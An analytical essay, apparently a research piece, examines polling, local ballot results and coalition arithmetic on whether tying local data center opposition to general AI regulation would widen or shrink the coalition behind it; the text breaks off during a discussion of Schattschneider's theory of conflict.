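# Does Linking Local Data Center Complaints to General AI Regulation Shrink the Coalition?

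## What a local data center fight and a general AI law each ask for

A data center is a building full of computers that train or run AI models and other software. Americans who live near a proposed one often fight it, usually over water, power bills, noise or the loss of farmland. Some campaigners want to turn that opposition into support for general AI regulation, meaning law that governs AI systems or their makers wherever they are, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. It is uncertain how this would affect the coalition, meaning the people, organizations and legislators who act for the same demand, whatever their reasons. It could bring in people who worry about AI but have never taken part in a zoning dispute. It could also drive away neighbors who only want to stop the data center.

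### Howell Township

In September 2025, developers wanted Howell Township, Michigan, to rezone 1,077 acres for a data center, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The land was mostly farmland, about 54 miles from Detroit, in a township of about 8,000 people. Local zoning rules set what owners may do with each piece of land. The planning commission, which advises the township's elected board, took up the request on September 23 and had to move to a larger hall because so many people came. Over a hundred of them spoke against the plan, and the meeting ran past two in the morning, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a newsletter article from spring 2026. The commission voted unanimously against the rezoning.

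The decision belonged to the board, which was more cautious. On November 20 it unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium on data centers. Mathews (2025) reported in *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township* that the moratorium covered future requests but not the pending one, by then known to be a $1 billion project for Meta. Opponents had wanted more. According to The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted*, one resident asked the board to refuse any data center in the township or "put it on the ballot", and a trustee moved to halt the pending rezoning too but found no support. Another trustee, Shane Fagan, told an unhappy audience that the farming families who owned the land should be able to sell it to anyone they liked.

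The developer withdrew the request in early December, the day before the board was due to hear it. Cory Alchin, a leader of the opponents, credited turnout, which was over 3,000 people across several meetings by Alchin's count in The Livingston Post's *Data center opponents say rezoning request withdrawal gives control back to township*. Alchin may well be right, but the developer had another reason to withdraw. The township and county planning commissions had both advised the board to reject the request, and withdrawing avoided the one-year wait to reapply that follows a rejection. The township passed up tax revenue that its officials had estimated at $20 million to $30 million a year, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Developer pulls rezoning request for proposed AI data center in Howell Township* (2025).

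A year later the board was still working on the rules. *Howell Twp Considers Ban on NDAs*, from the local radio station WHMI, announces a hearing on November 17, 2026, on an ordinance for data centers and other heavy land uses. A moratorium was about to expire, and the township was considering a ban on non-disclosure agreements, which can keep officials from discussing a developer's plans.

### The movement by December 2026

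Two of Howell's neighbors quickly adopted moratoriums of their own, Genoa Township in February 2026 and Brighton Township without any application before it. Nationally, developers canceled more than 25 projects worth over $50 billion in 2025 after local opposition, according to a count by the energy news site Heatmap that Understanding AI cites. Forty percent of projects that met local opposition ended in cancellation. The opposition may not have caused every cancellation, as the Howell withdrawal suggests, but the numbers are large either way. By spring 2026, legislators in 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new construction.

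Opponents also lose. In May 2026 the board of Lowell Township, Michigan, voted down a moratorium that many residents had come to support, drawing boos and calls for a recall (Pendell, 2026). In October, officials near Detroit approved plans for a Google data center campus after months of opposition (Molina, 2026, *Van Buren Township officials approve plans for controversial Google data center campus*). Two weeks later, however, officials in a township south of Lansing told a developer to "cease all efforts" within days of hearing about a possible project (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*).

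When voters decide directly, the results are much more lopsided. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections. Voters came down on the side of limits in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted them by kind:

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
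|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Ban large ones, or ban all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Approved |
| Impose a six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Extend zoning to land without it | 2 | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers who seek tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
| Record opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
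| Record support, without legal force | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezone land or permit data centers on it | 5 | Defeated |
| Uphold a village's negotiating terms with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Tighten review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

Harwood, in the last row, was the industry's only win that day, by 325 votes to 105. But its mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to reading the result as a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

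A slightly different figure, 46 of 47, has circulated as the election result, including in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), by the law professor Aziz Huq. It actually covers the whole year up to November 13. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts the 41 measures of November 3 plus six earlier ones, all six of which went against data centers. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures allowing up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That makes the tally 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote later in the month.

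These votes somewhat overstate national opposition to data centers. Citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the November measures (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so the towns that voted were disproportionately ones where people were already angry enough to collect signatures. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures. But the margins were wide, with 77% of voters overall against data centers by Mahoney's figure, and opposition in Ohio extends beyond the towns with a measure on the ballot. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell 2026) reports that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

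### What a town can decide, and what it cannot

Every binding measure in the table concerns land, buildings or public money, which are what American local governments control. Williamstown Township's *Data Center Regulations* (2026), a Michigan draft, is typical. It would require a large data center to get a special land use approval and an approved site plan and to meet design requirements, with penalties for violations. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on projects above 50 acres, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A moratorium gives local governments time to write rules like these. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, defended using moratoriums this way in Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026).

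Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, imposed a six-month moratorium on major electrical infrastructure to delay a $1.2 billion data center that the University of Michigan is planning with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*. But the law limits what towns and their residents can do, even locally. In Independence, Missouri, opponents petitioned for a vote on tax incentives for a data center, and a judge ruled in March 2026 that the ordinance could not go to a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

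None of these powers applies to the AI models themselves. Howell's board could refuse Meta a site, but it had no say over how Meta tests its models, who can use them, or when it releases them. A company that loses a site can also look for another. After a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north. If enough towns refuse, building gets slower and more expensive, which might slow AI development somewhat, but no single town controls that.

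General AI regulation instead targets AI companies and their systems. It includes bills to track jobs lost to AI and to protect children from chatbots. Safety law matters most for this question. It can require companies to test their systems, report serious accidents to the government, and perhaps get official approval before release. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was an AI safety bill.

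Some supporters of such laws want them because of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or loss of human control, through misuse or its own actions. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a prominent example, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have similar concerns. For people with this fear, the location of the computers hardly matters, because a model dangerous enough to threaten everyone would threaten the people of Howell even if the company trained it in North Carolina. They therefore want a national or international rule, and a victory at the planning commission can seem almost irrelevant to them.

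A higher government can also cancel or block the laws of lower ones, which is called preemption. A state can take siting decisions away from its townships, whose powers come from the state, and Congress can bar states from regulating AI models. Preemption can favor either side. In spring 2026, Ohio campaigners began gathering signatures for a statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, which would have overridden any town that wanted such a data center.

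### Four kinds of widening

A campaign that began with a narrow aim widens when it adds reasons, demands, partners or a higher level of government. It can add any one of these without the others.

Adding reasons to oppose a data center doesn't change what a campaign asks for. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people at the door bring up utility bills and data centers. Davis adds an argument about who bears the burden, saying that companies choose "marginalized and predominantly Black communities". Someone who cares only about the bill can still vote the same way as someone who is persuaded by that argument.

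Some Howell residents made a new demand in November 2025, when they went from opposing one rezoning to opposing data centers anywhere in the township. The proposal to ban non-disclosure agreements is another new demand, and it could appeal to a resident who dislikes secrecy but has no objection to data centers.

Partners can come from the next township over. The Livingston Post's *In packed meeting, people push Howell Township planners to recommend moratorium* reports that a Handy Township resident spoke against the project at a Howell meeting because part of the land lay in Handy. Partners can also be much further from the original dispute, such as a group that offers to help because it worries about human extinction.

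The Ohio petition is a clear example of action at a higher level of government, a proposal to apply the same kind of ban that towns were passing to the whole state.

Linking data centers to general AI law usually means moving the fight to a higher level of government, adding demands, broadening the arguments and bringing in new groups, all at once. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The bill took a local demand to Congress and added a demand for AI legislation. Sanders spoke of jobs, privacy and "our very survival as human beings", which gave people in labor and AI safety groups reasons to join. If such a campaign then loses supporters, it will be hard to tell which change drove them away.

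### Four things that can shrink

A coalition's size can be measured in more than one way. The easiest is to use polls or votes to find the share of the public in favor. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, for example, 66% of voters backed a rule requiring voter approval for large tax-incentive districts.

Fewer people often act on a cause than support it. Opponents of a data center zoning plan in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611 valid signatures to challenge it and collected 21,029. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 they needed. AI safety has even fewer active campaigners. Their San Francisco march in March 2026, the largest AI safety protest in US history, drew 200 people, while a planning meeting in a township of 8,000 drew hundreds.

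Member organizations matter because they bring staff, money and mailing lists. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed SB 1047, so unions and AI safety groups can work together. But Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

Finally there are votes in a legislature, or on a township board. Lowell Township had the crowd and lost the vote.

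A campaign that gains sponsoring organizations can lose some of its most committed people as a result. In February 2026 two British groups, Pause AI, which focuses on AI safety, and Pull the Plug, which leans left, held a joint protest. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could end humanity, attended and came away unwilling to "lend weight" to what felt like a generic protest against big technology companies. His reaction shows how such a loss can happen, but one attendee is thin evidence of a general pattern.

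### What each side has at stake

AI safety campaigners have the clearest reason to want a link, because they are few and the local movement has the crowds. Local opponents have less obvious reasons, since they are winning most of their votes without mentioning extinction. Dan Bonello, who organized against the Howell project, described a crowd that ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers and said, "It's not political." A national cause could make it political. But moratoriums expire, developers come back or move nearby, and only a higher government can stop a project from moving to the next county.

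Companies that build data centers have different options depending on whether they face a few hundred separate land disputes or one movement against AI. They can respond to a land dispute by choosing another site, installing quieter cooling or paying more in taxes, but none of those would satisfy someone who wants the AI models themselves controlled. A general AI law would also apply wherever they build. But a fight in Congress would let them seek a federal law that preempts state and local limits, which no township board can grant.

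## Finding out who opposes data centers and why

An organizer needs to know who is already in a local campaign before adding a national demand to it. They can find out by making a coalition map, a table with a row for each group and columns for its reasons, how strongly its members feel, and what would satisfy them. The last column matters most because it shows who might leave once the local dispute is settled.

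The information comes from polls, records of public hearings and studies of particular disputes, which cover different people. Most poll respondents have never faced a data center proposal in their own town, while most people who speak at hearings have, and cared enough to attend.

### How large the opposition is

Heatmap's polling shows the clearest trend, because it asked registered voters the same question four times in a year. In August 2025, about 43% supported a data center nearby and 42% opposed one, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and 75% in August, when more than six in ten voters strongly opposed one.

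The level of opposition is less certain than the trend. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71% opposed in March 2026. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, puts opposition at only 49% around the same time. Gallup offered degrees of support and opposition but no neutral option. Annenberg also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in its next survey, so some of Gallup's 71% probably lean only mildly against data centers. Strong opposition is more consistent, at 48% in Gallup's survey and 44% in Annenberg's later one.

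A May 2026 poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, is far out of line with other polls. It found 38% of respondents in favor of a data center near their home and 34% against, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Heatmap found twice as much opposition that month. Milltown's work for AI labs is a reason for caution, but differences in question wording or in the online panels could also explain the gap. Even in Milltown's poll, 49% supported a moratorium and only 16% opposed one.

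Axios reports that only 8% of the opponents in the Milltown poll knew of a data center near their home. Fortune (2026) gives the 8% as a share of all Americans, so one of the two accounts is wrong, but the number is small either way. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 445 counties with at least one local restriction by October 2026, 256 of which had no recorded project. Opposition therefore already extends beyond people who live near building sites, which is somewhat encouraging for campaigners who want to widen it further.

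### The reasons people give

In April 2026 Gallup ran a web survey that asked people to explain their position on data centers in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth raised quality of life, such as traffic or wanting the land used for something else, and a similar share raised costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the few remaining opponents had concerns about AI.

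The University of Virginia's National Security Institute got similar answers when it surveyed more than 3,200 adults. It found 65% opposed, and its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) lists "water", "resources" and "environment" as the words opponents used most.

Voters express more concern about energy prices than about water when the pollster supplies the options. In December 2025, 65% of voters were "very concerned" about the effect of data centers on energy prices and 51% about their effect on resources such as water and land, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. Water may come to mind first partly because of the news. Press accounts of local opposition cite it more often than any other reason, according to a Heatmap analysis that Understanding AI quotes. Understanding AI also argues that data centers use little water compared with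 farms and factories, and some AI safety advocates agree. That makes an alliance awkward, because some of the new partners think its most popular argument is wrong.

A poll by researchers at Harvard and MIT points to quality of life, a broader concern than water or electricity prices. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large data center in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support it. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices, but the estimated effect fell by about half once the researchers accounted for the other four beliefs. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from the Salata Institute, a climate institute at Harvard, reports that quality of life then mattered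 nearly three times as much as any other factor. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* reports that it mattered twice as much as electricity prices.

This result is hard to interpret because someone who dislikes a data center for any reason will probably also predict that it will make life worse. The answer may partly restate the opposition instead of explaining it. Still, the result suggests that lower bills alone would not win over many opponents.

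### Whether AI itself is a reason

Gallup's answers suggest that AI is a minor reason. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) suggests that it is a major one. In May 2026 the polling company gave 1,000 adults a list and asked which items they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community:

| What people would think about | Share |
|---|---|
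| Paying more for energy or water | 58.8% |
| Pollution and other harm to the environment | 50.4% |
| AI or automation taking people's jobs | 43.7% |
| Society getting worse because of AI | 36.5% |
| More local jobs | 27.1% |
| More local tax revenue | 26.7% |
| Society getting better because of AI | 13.6% |

A list prompts people to tick worries they would not have thought of, while an open question collects only what comes to mind first. So AI is probably a background worry for many opponents but the main reason for few. This fits the University of Virginia survey, in which close to 80% of both opponents and supporters said that all five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced them.

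The National Security Institute has since made a much stronger claim. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) used a randomized experiment to compare data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. It concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but judge the AI industry as a whole when they judge a data center. If that is right, many local opponents are already close to supporting general AI regulation.

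There is reason to doubt that conclusion. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard-MIT poll, concluded that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects. In that poll, data centers scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. But opinion has moved a lot since November 2025, so both conclusions could have been right when the researchers reached them.

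The other reason comes from Annenberg's summer survey, which compared people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Of those who had never used it, 54% expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of the most frequent users. That gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and other traits. But opposition to a local data center was 64% among nonusers and 60% among both light and heavy users. If opposition mainly reflected people's views of AI, frequent users should be much less opposed. Frequent users may like the tools and distrust the companies, which would reconcile the two studies, but that is speculation.

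### Opposition rose while views of AI stayed the same

The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence on whether anger at data centers carries over into support for AI regulation, because they covered both topics. The first ran in February and March 2026. The second ran from June 16 to July 19 and had a nationally representative sample of 1,320 adult citizens, most of whom responded online, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

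| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Support them | 21% | 14% |
| Expect AI's effect on the US over ten years to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 68% |

Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points, the largest change on any AI question in these surveys. Neither of the broader views about AI changed by more than chance would explain. So millions of people turned against local data centers, apparently without becoming more hostile to AI. Something else must have changed their minds, perhaps electricity bills or news about data centers.

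The regulation figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because demand for regulation was already so high. If the new opponents, about 12% of the public, had the same views as everyone else in the spring, 68% of them already thought the government was doing too little. The rest, who could still have been persuaded, make up only about 4% of the public. A survey with a 3.5-point margin of error could easily miss a change of that size, even if all of them had been persuaded.

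The question on AI's effects is a better test because, in the spring, 58% of people did not expect a negative effect. If every new opponent of data centers had come to expect one, the share expecting a negative effect would have risen by about seven points. It fell by three, so a large spillover is unlikely, although a small one could have gone unnoticed.

The surveys also cannot show whether people now care more. Someone who mildly favored AI regulation in March might feel strongly about it by July and still give the same answer. Salience, the weight a person gives an issue when deciding how to vote or whether to act, may matter more than the percentage who favor regulation, because AI safety groups already have most of the public nominally on their side but lack supporters who will act.

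The surveys also don't show what would happen if campaigners linked data center complaints to AI regulation. A few, including Sanders, already did, but most people who turned against data centers that spring had probably never met anyone who made the connection.

"Regulation" can also mean many things. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, people expected AI to do the most harm to personal privacy, children's safety online and jobs. Someone with those worries might well want a law on chatbots for children but have no opinion on safety testing.

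### Differences by party

Republicans oppose data centers less than Democrats do, but the gap varies by poll. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed. The gap was wider in a July Politico poll, in which 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Donald Trump's opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*. The Texas Politics Project found in August 2026 that Texas Republicans were almost evenly split, with 45% in favor and 43% against, while Texas Democrats opposed data centers by 75% to 15%.

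The partisan difference nearly disappears when towns vote. Miklian matched 38 of the places that voted on data centers in November 2026 to their presidential results. Trump had won 29 of them, and all 38 backed the restrictive side. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, 79.7% voted for limits. In Granville, Ohio, where Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did. Miklian's list apparently leaves out Harwood, the industry's one win that day, but adding it would not change the pattern. Perhaps a specific project worries Republicans more than a hypothetical one, or perhaps towns with unusually strong opposition were more likely to hold votes.

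Republican and Democratic politicians also emphasize different concerns. According to Grist, Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs that tracks local disputes, reported that Republican officials often raise tax breaks and strain on the power grid, while Democrats focus on the environment and resource use. Voters differ less. In the University of Virginia survey, voters in both parties used "water" and "power" most often, though Democrats were much more likely to say "environment".

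Demand for AI regulation also crosses party lines. In Annenberg's survey, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, so opinions on AI would not obviously prevent a wider campaign. A more likely problem is that Republicans would come to see the campaign as a Democratic cause, particularly now that Trump has defended the industry (Levy 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Losing Republicans would weaken the coalition, because most of the towns that voted for limits in November are Republican.

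### What people say at hearings

Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, transcribed 1,707 local government meetings where data centers were discussed, then used an AI model to sort the discussions by topic and tone. Land use, electricity, infrastructure, other utilities and water each came up in roughly 25% to 40% of the meetings. Noise and traffic came up in 10% to 15%.

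Officials were much more positive about data centers than residents were. Positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials spoke, while negative remarks led by about 60 points where members of the public did most of the talking. People who attend hearings are not a random sample, since homeowners with free time are especially likely to come. But the gap is large, and it helps explain why boards like Lowell Township's vote against the wishes of the crowd at their hearings.

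The topics are close to those in Gallup's survey, but the study didn't measure how often speakers brought up AI itself, because its coding scheme had no category for it. Some people clearly do raise it, since Grist lists "existential fears about AI" among the reasons people turn up.

Secrecy is a far more prominent complaint in actual disputes than in polls. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), written for the consultancy Carbon Direct, examined nearly 500 documents from seven canceled or stalled projects. The most consistent argument against the projects concerned non-disclosure agreements, hidden customers and closed-door negotiations. Secrecy was also a common complaint in *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), which studied 798 Reddit posts and their comments. Resource use made up 42.8% of the arguments against data centers, and secrecy and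 the siting process made up 34.2%. The study may slightly overstate the share for resource use, because its rules counted any post that expressed concern about water or electricity as opposed.

Poll respondents probably don't mention secrecy because they are imagining a hypothetical data center, and nobody has hidden anything from them yet. Secrecy could be the most useful local complaint for a wider campaign, because people who resent a company for concealing its plans from the township might also support a law that requires AI companies to disclose their safety tests. This is a guess about how people would respond.

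### What would satisfy each group

Residents who fight the same project may want it gone, want time to study it, or want better terms, as Miklian points out. A policy can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centers in March 2026 but let two projects already in permitting go ahead. The pause gave residents time to influence the rules for future projects but didn't help those who wanted to stop the two already in permitting.

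The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. The answers are hypothetical, and people may name a high price to show how strongly they feel. Still, the tax revenue that Howell officials expected works out to roughly $2,500 to $3,750 a year per resident, so a few years' revenue could cover the median price if residents regarded that revenue as theirs. Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) also reports that better terms reverse majority support for a local ban.

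People's actions make it easier to judge how strongly they feel. In Verasight's poll, 40% said they would sign a petition against a local data center, 28% would contact an official and 20% would attend a protest, though real turnout is lower than these stated intentions. Organization and local law also affect whether opposition leads to a ban. Michigan and Texas residents support a state ban at similar rates, but 12 Michigan counties have a ban and only one Texas county does, according to Caltech.

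All this suggests a map roughly like the one below. The last column is partly guesswork, and one person can belong to several groups.

| Group | Main reasons | How strongly they feel | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors of the site | Land use, noise, water, rural character | Very strongly; they fill meetings | The project goes elsewhere |
| People worried about bills | Electricity and water prices | Widespread concern, less action | Developers pay for the grid upgrades they need |
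| People angry about secrecy | Non-disclosure agreements, late notice | Strongly, once there is a proposal | Disclosure and a public vote |
| Environmental groups | Water, pollution, emissions | Strongly, and beyond one site | State limits or reviews |
| People hostile to AI | Job losses, harm to society, catastrophic risk | Hard to tell; few name it unprompted | Nothing a town can offer |
| People with mild or mixed views | Jobs and taxes against local costs | Weakly | Better terms |

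Some of these groups could get what they want without any AI law. For people worried about electricity bills, Representative Josh Riley of New York has introduced the Fair Data Act, which would make data center companies pay for the power generation and transmission they need.

A map like this also needs to show which communities are missing. Gutierrez found that the areas around 46 projects that opponents had stopped or stalled were close to the national average, though slightly whiter and with modestly higher incomes. Poorer communities and those with more nonwhite residents were almost entirely absent. The study covered only successful opposition, so it cannot show whether these communities object less or object and lose.

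### Who favors data centers

About a quarter of Americans favored a local data center in Gallup's March survey. In the April follow-up, two-thirds of supporters cited economic benefits, with 55% naming jobs and 13% tax revenue. Few mentioned the benefits of AI. Supporters, too, mostly focus on local effects, so arguing that AI is dangerous would not address their main reason for wanting the project.

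Opponents often share some of these hopes. Nearly two-thirds of people in the Harvard-MIT poll expected a data center to create long-term jobs, but only 40% supported one.

Landowners have more at stake than most supporters. Only a few farming families in Howell wanted to sell, but each stood to gain a lot. Officials want the tax revenue, and building unions want the construction work. National advocates do make an argument about AI. In Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, compares data centers to highways and argues that a country cannot lead in AI while opposing the infrastructure it needs.

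Supporters among the general public are much less vocal than opponents. In Verasight's poll, fewer than one in ten people said they would contact an official or speak at a meeting in favor of a data center, so most of the pressure on a town to approve one comes from the developer, the landowners and the town's own officials.

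## Working out whether a wider demand gains or loses supporters

A coalition map shows which groups are in a campaign, but an organizer also has to estimate how many of their members would stay, and how many outsiders would join, if the campaign asked for AI rules as well. A natural starting point is the overlap, the share of people who support both demands. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both are majorities, but that doesn't mean most people hold both views.

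### How large the overlap could be

Picture 100 people who match the survey. Sixty-one oppose a local data center and 39 don't. To make the overlap as small as possible, put as many as you can of the 68 people who want more regulation among those 39. The remaining 29 have to be among the opponents, so at least 29 people hold both views. And at most 61 can, because only 61 people oppose data centers at all. If *a* and *b* are the two shares, then:

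max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. If data center opponents are as likely as everyone else to want more regulation, the two views are independent and the overlap is 0.61 × 0.68, or about 41%.

| | Both views | Only oppose data centers | Only want more AI regulation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 29 | 32 | 39 | 0 |
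| Independent views | 41 | 20 | 27 | 12 |
| Largest overlap | 61 | 0 | 7 | 32 |

All three rows would produce the same two headlines. Yet more than half of data center opponents in the top row are satisfied with current AI regulation or think there is too much of it, while all opponents in the bottom row want more. Separate polls cannot show which row describes the public, because each poll gives only one total.

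Breaking the results down by party doesn't narrow the range of possible overlap. Among Democrats, 69% opposed data centers and 80% wanted more regulation, so between 49% and 69% held both views. The same arithmetic gives 12% to 54% for Republicans and 14% to 53% for independents. Averaging the three parties gives the original bounds of 29% and 61%, apart from rounding. If the two views were independent within each party, the overall overlap would be about 42%, so Democrats' greater likelihood of holding each view adds only about a point.

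A reasonable guess about how many people belong to two groups at once can be well off, as an example from household debt shows. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) used the answers that 3,360 people gave the Pew Research Center in 2019. Based only on the share with credit card debt and the share with a car loan, the share with both could have been anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. Assuming that the two debts were unrelated among people who own investments, and among people who don't, gave an estimate of 21.2%, but 28.0% actually had both. Having a commercial AI model fill in the answers one after another gave a worse estimate, 16.1%. An organizer who guesses a 41% overlap for data centers and AI regulation could easily be off by as much.

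More detail about the respondents does not necessarily solve this. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) used a survey of 4,000 people by the publisher HarperCollins to imitate two surveys, one on whether people owned an e-book reader and one on how many hours they read. Both imitation surveys recorded gender, age, work status and income, but the range of possible values for each combination of answers was still 16 to 17 percentage points wide.

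Asking the same people both questions would measure the overlap. Researchers who combine surveys call a small extra sample that answers both "glue". Annenberg already asked both in one survey, so anyone with the individual responses could count the overlap. For a single town, a random sample of 400 people would estimate it to within about five percentage points.

Even an exact figure for the overlap would not be enough to predict support for the wider demand. The quarter of Annenberg's respondents who took no side on data centers are outside the overlap, but some of them might sign a petition against one if it also asked for AI rules, depending on how much they care about each demand.

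### A town of 100 people

Suppose a hypothetical town has 100 residents and two demands, to stop a proposed data center and to pass AI rules. Each resident scores each demand from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favor). Residents back a demand if they score it above zero, and they back a package of both if their two scores add up to more than zero.

| Group | People | Stop the data center | AI rules | Sum |
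|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors with no view on AI rules | 40 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Neighbors who dislike AI rules | 15 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| People mildly worried about AI | 20 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| People who want the data center and AI rules | 10 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| People against both demands | 15 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

The narrow demand, stopping the data center, has 55 backers. The package loses the 15 neighbors who dislike AI rules and gains the 20 people who are mildly worried about AI, for a total of 60 backers. But the people who leave care more than the people who join, so the total intensity, the sum of the backers' scores, falls from 150 (40 × 3 + 15 × 2) to 140 (40 × 3 + 20 × 1).

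Nobody in this town supports both demands, but the package still has a majority because 60 people each like one demand and don't mind the other. So a package can succeed even if few people support both of its demands. The number of people who actively dislike one of them matters more.

The package also adds opponents. The narrow demand has 55 people for it, 25 against and 20 who don't care. The package has 60 for and 40 against, so its lead is 20 people instead of 30. In a referendum where people who don't care stay home, the narrow demand would get 69% of the vote and the package 60%.

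The package looks even worse on turnout at hearings. If only people with a total of 2 or more attend, the narrow demand brings 55 people and the package brings 40.

Combining the demands also adds far more supporters for AI rules than for the neighbors' cause. AI rules alone would have 30 people for and 30 against, so joining the package doubles their backers. The neighbors gain five backers but have a smaller crowd at the hearing. An AI safety campaigner and a neighbor could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to join forces.

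Changing one number can reverse the result. If the 15 neighbors who dislike AI rules scored them −1 instead of −3, they would back the package. It would then have 75 backers and an intensity of 155, ahead of the narrow demand on both measures. If instead the 20 people mildly worried about AI slightly wanted the data center, perhaps for the tax revenue, and scored stopping it −1 instead of 0, each person's scores would sum to zero and the package would fall to 40 backers.

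The package might do worse in a real town than in this one, because the rule doesn't compare it with any alternative demand. The 40 neighbors score it +3 because they assume it is as likely as the narrow demand to stop the data center. If they think asking for AI rules makes a victory less likely, they have a reason to start a separate petition about the data center alone, and the 15 who dislike AI rules would sign that one too. Some neighbors with no view on AI rules might also leave if the campaign began to look like the other party's project.

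### Theories of how conflicts grow and split

Three older theories, two from political science and one from sociology, deal with this problem, and each applies to a different part of the table.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on how far bystanders get involved. Bystanders never split exactly evenly between the two sides, so every newcomer shifts the balance. The losing side should therefore try to enlarge the conflict, and the winning side should try to keep it small.

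By that reasoning, AI safety groups should want a bigger audience, and so should developers who keep losing local votes. Residents who lose before a township board also have a reason to widen the fight, but they can do that by forcing a local referendum, without mentioning AI.

Schattschneider also warned that conflicts compete with each other. A new dividing line splits old allies and brings old opponents together. In the invented town, the 15 neighbors who dislike AI rules and the 10 people who want the data center start on opposite sides but end up opposing the package together.

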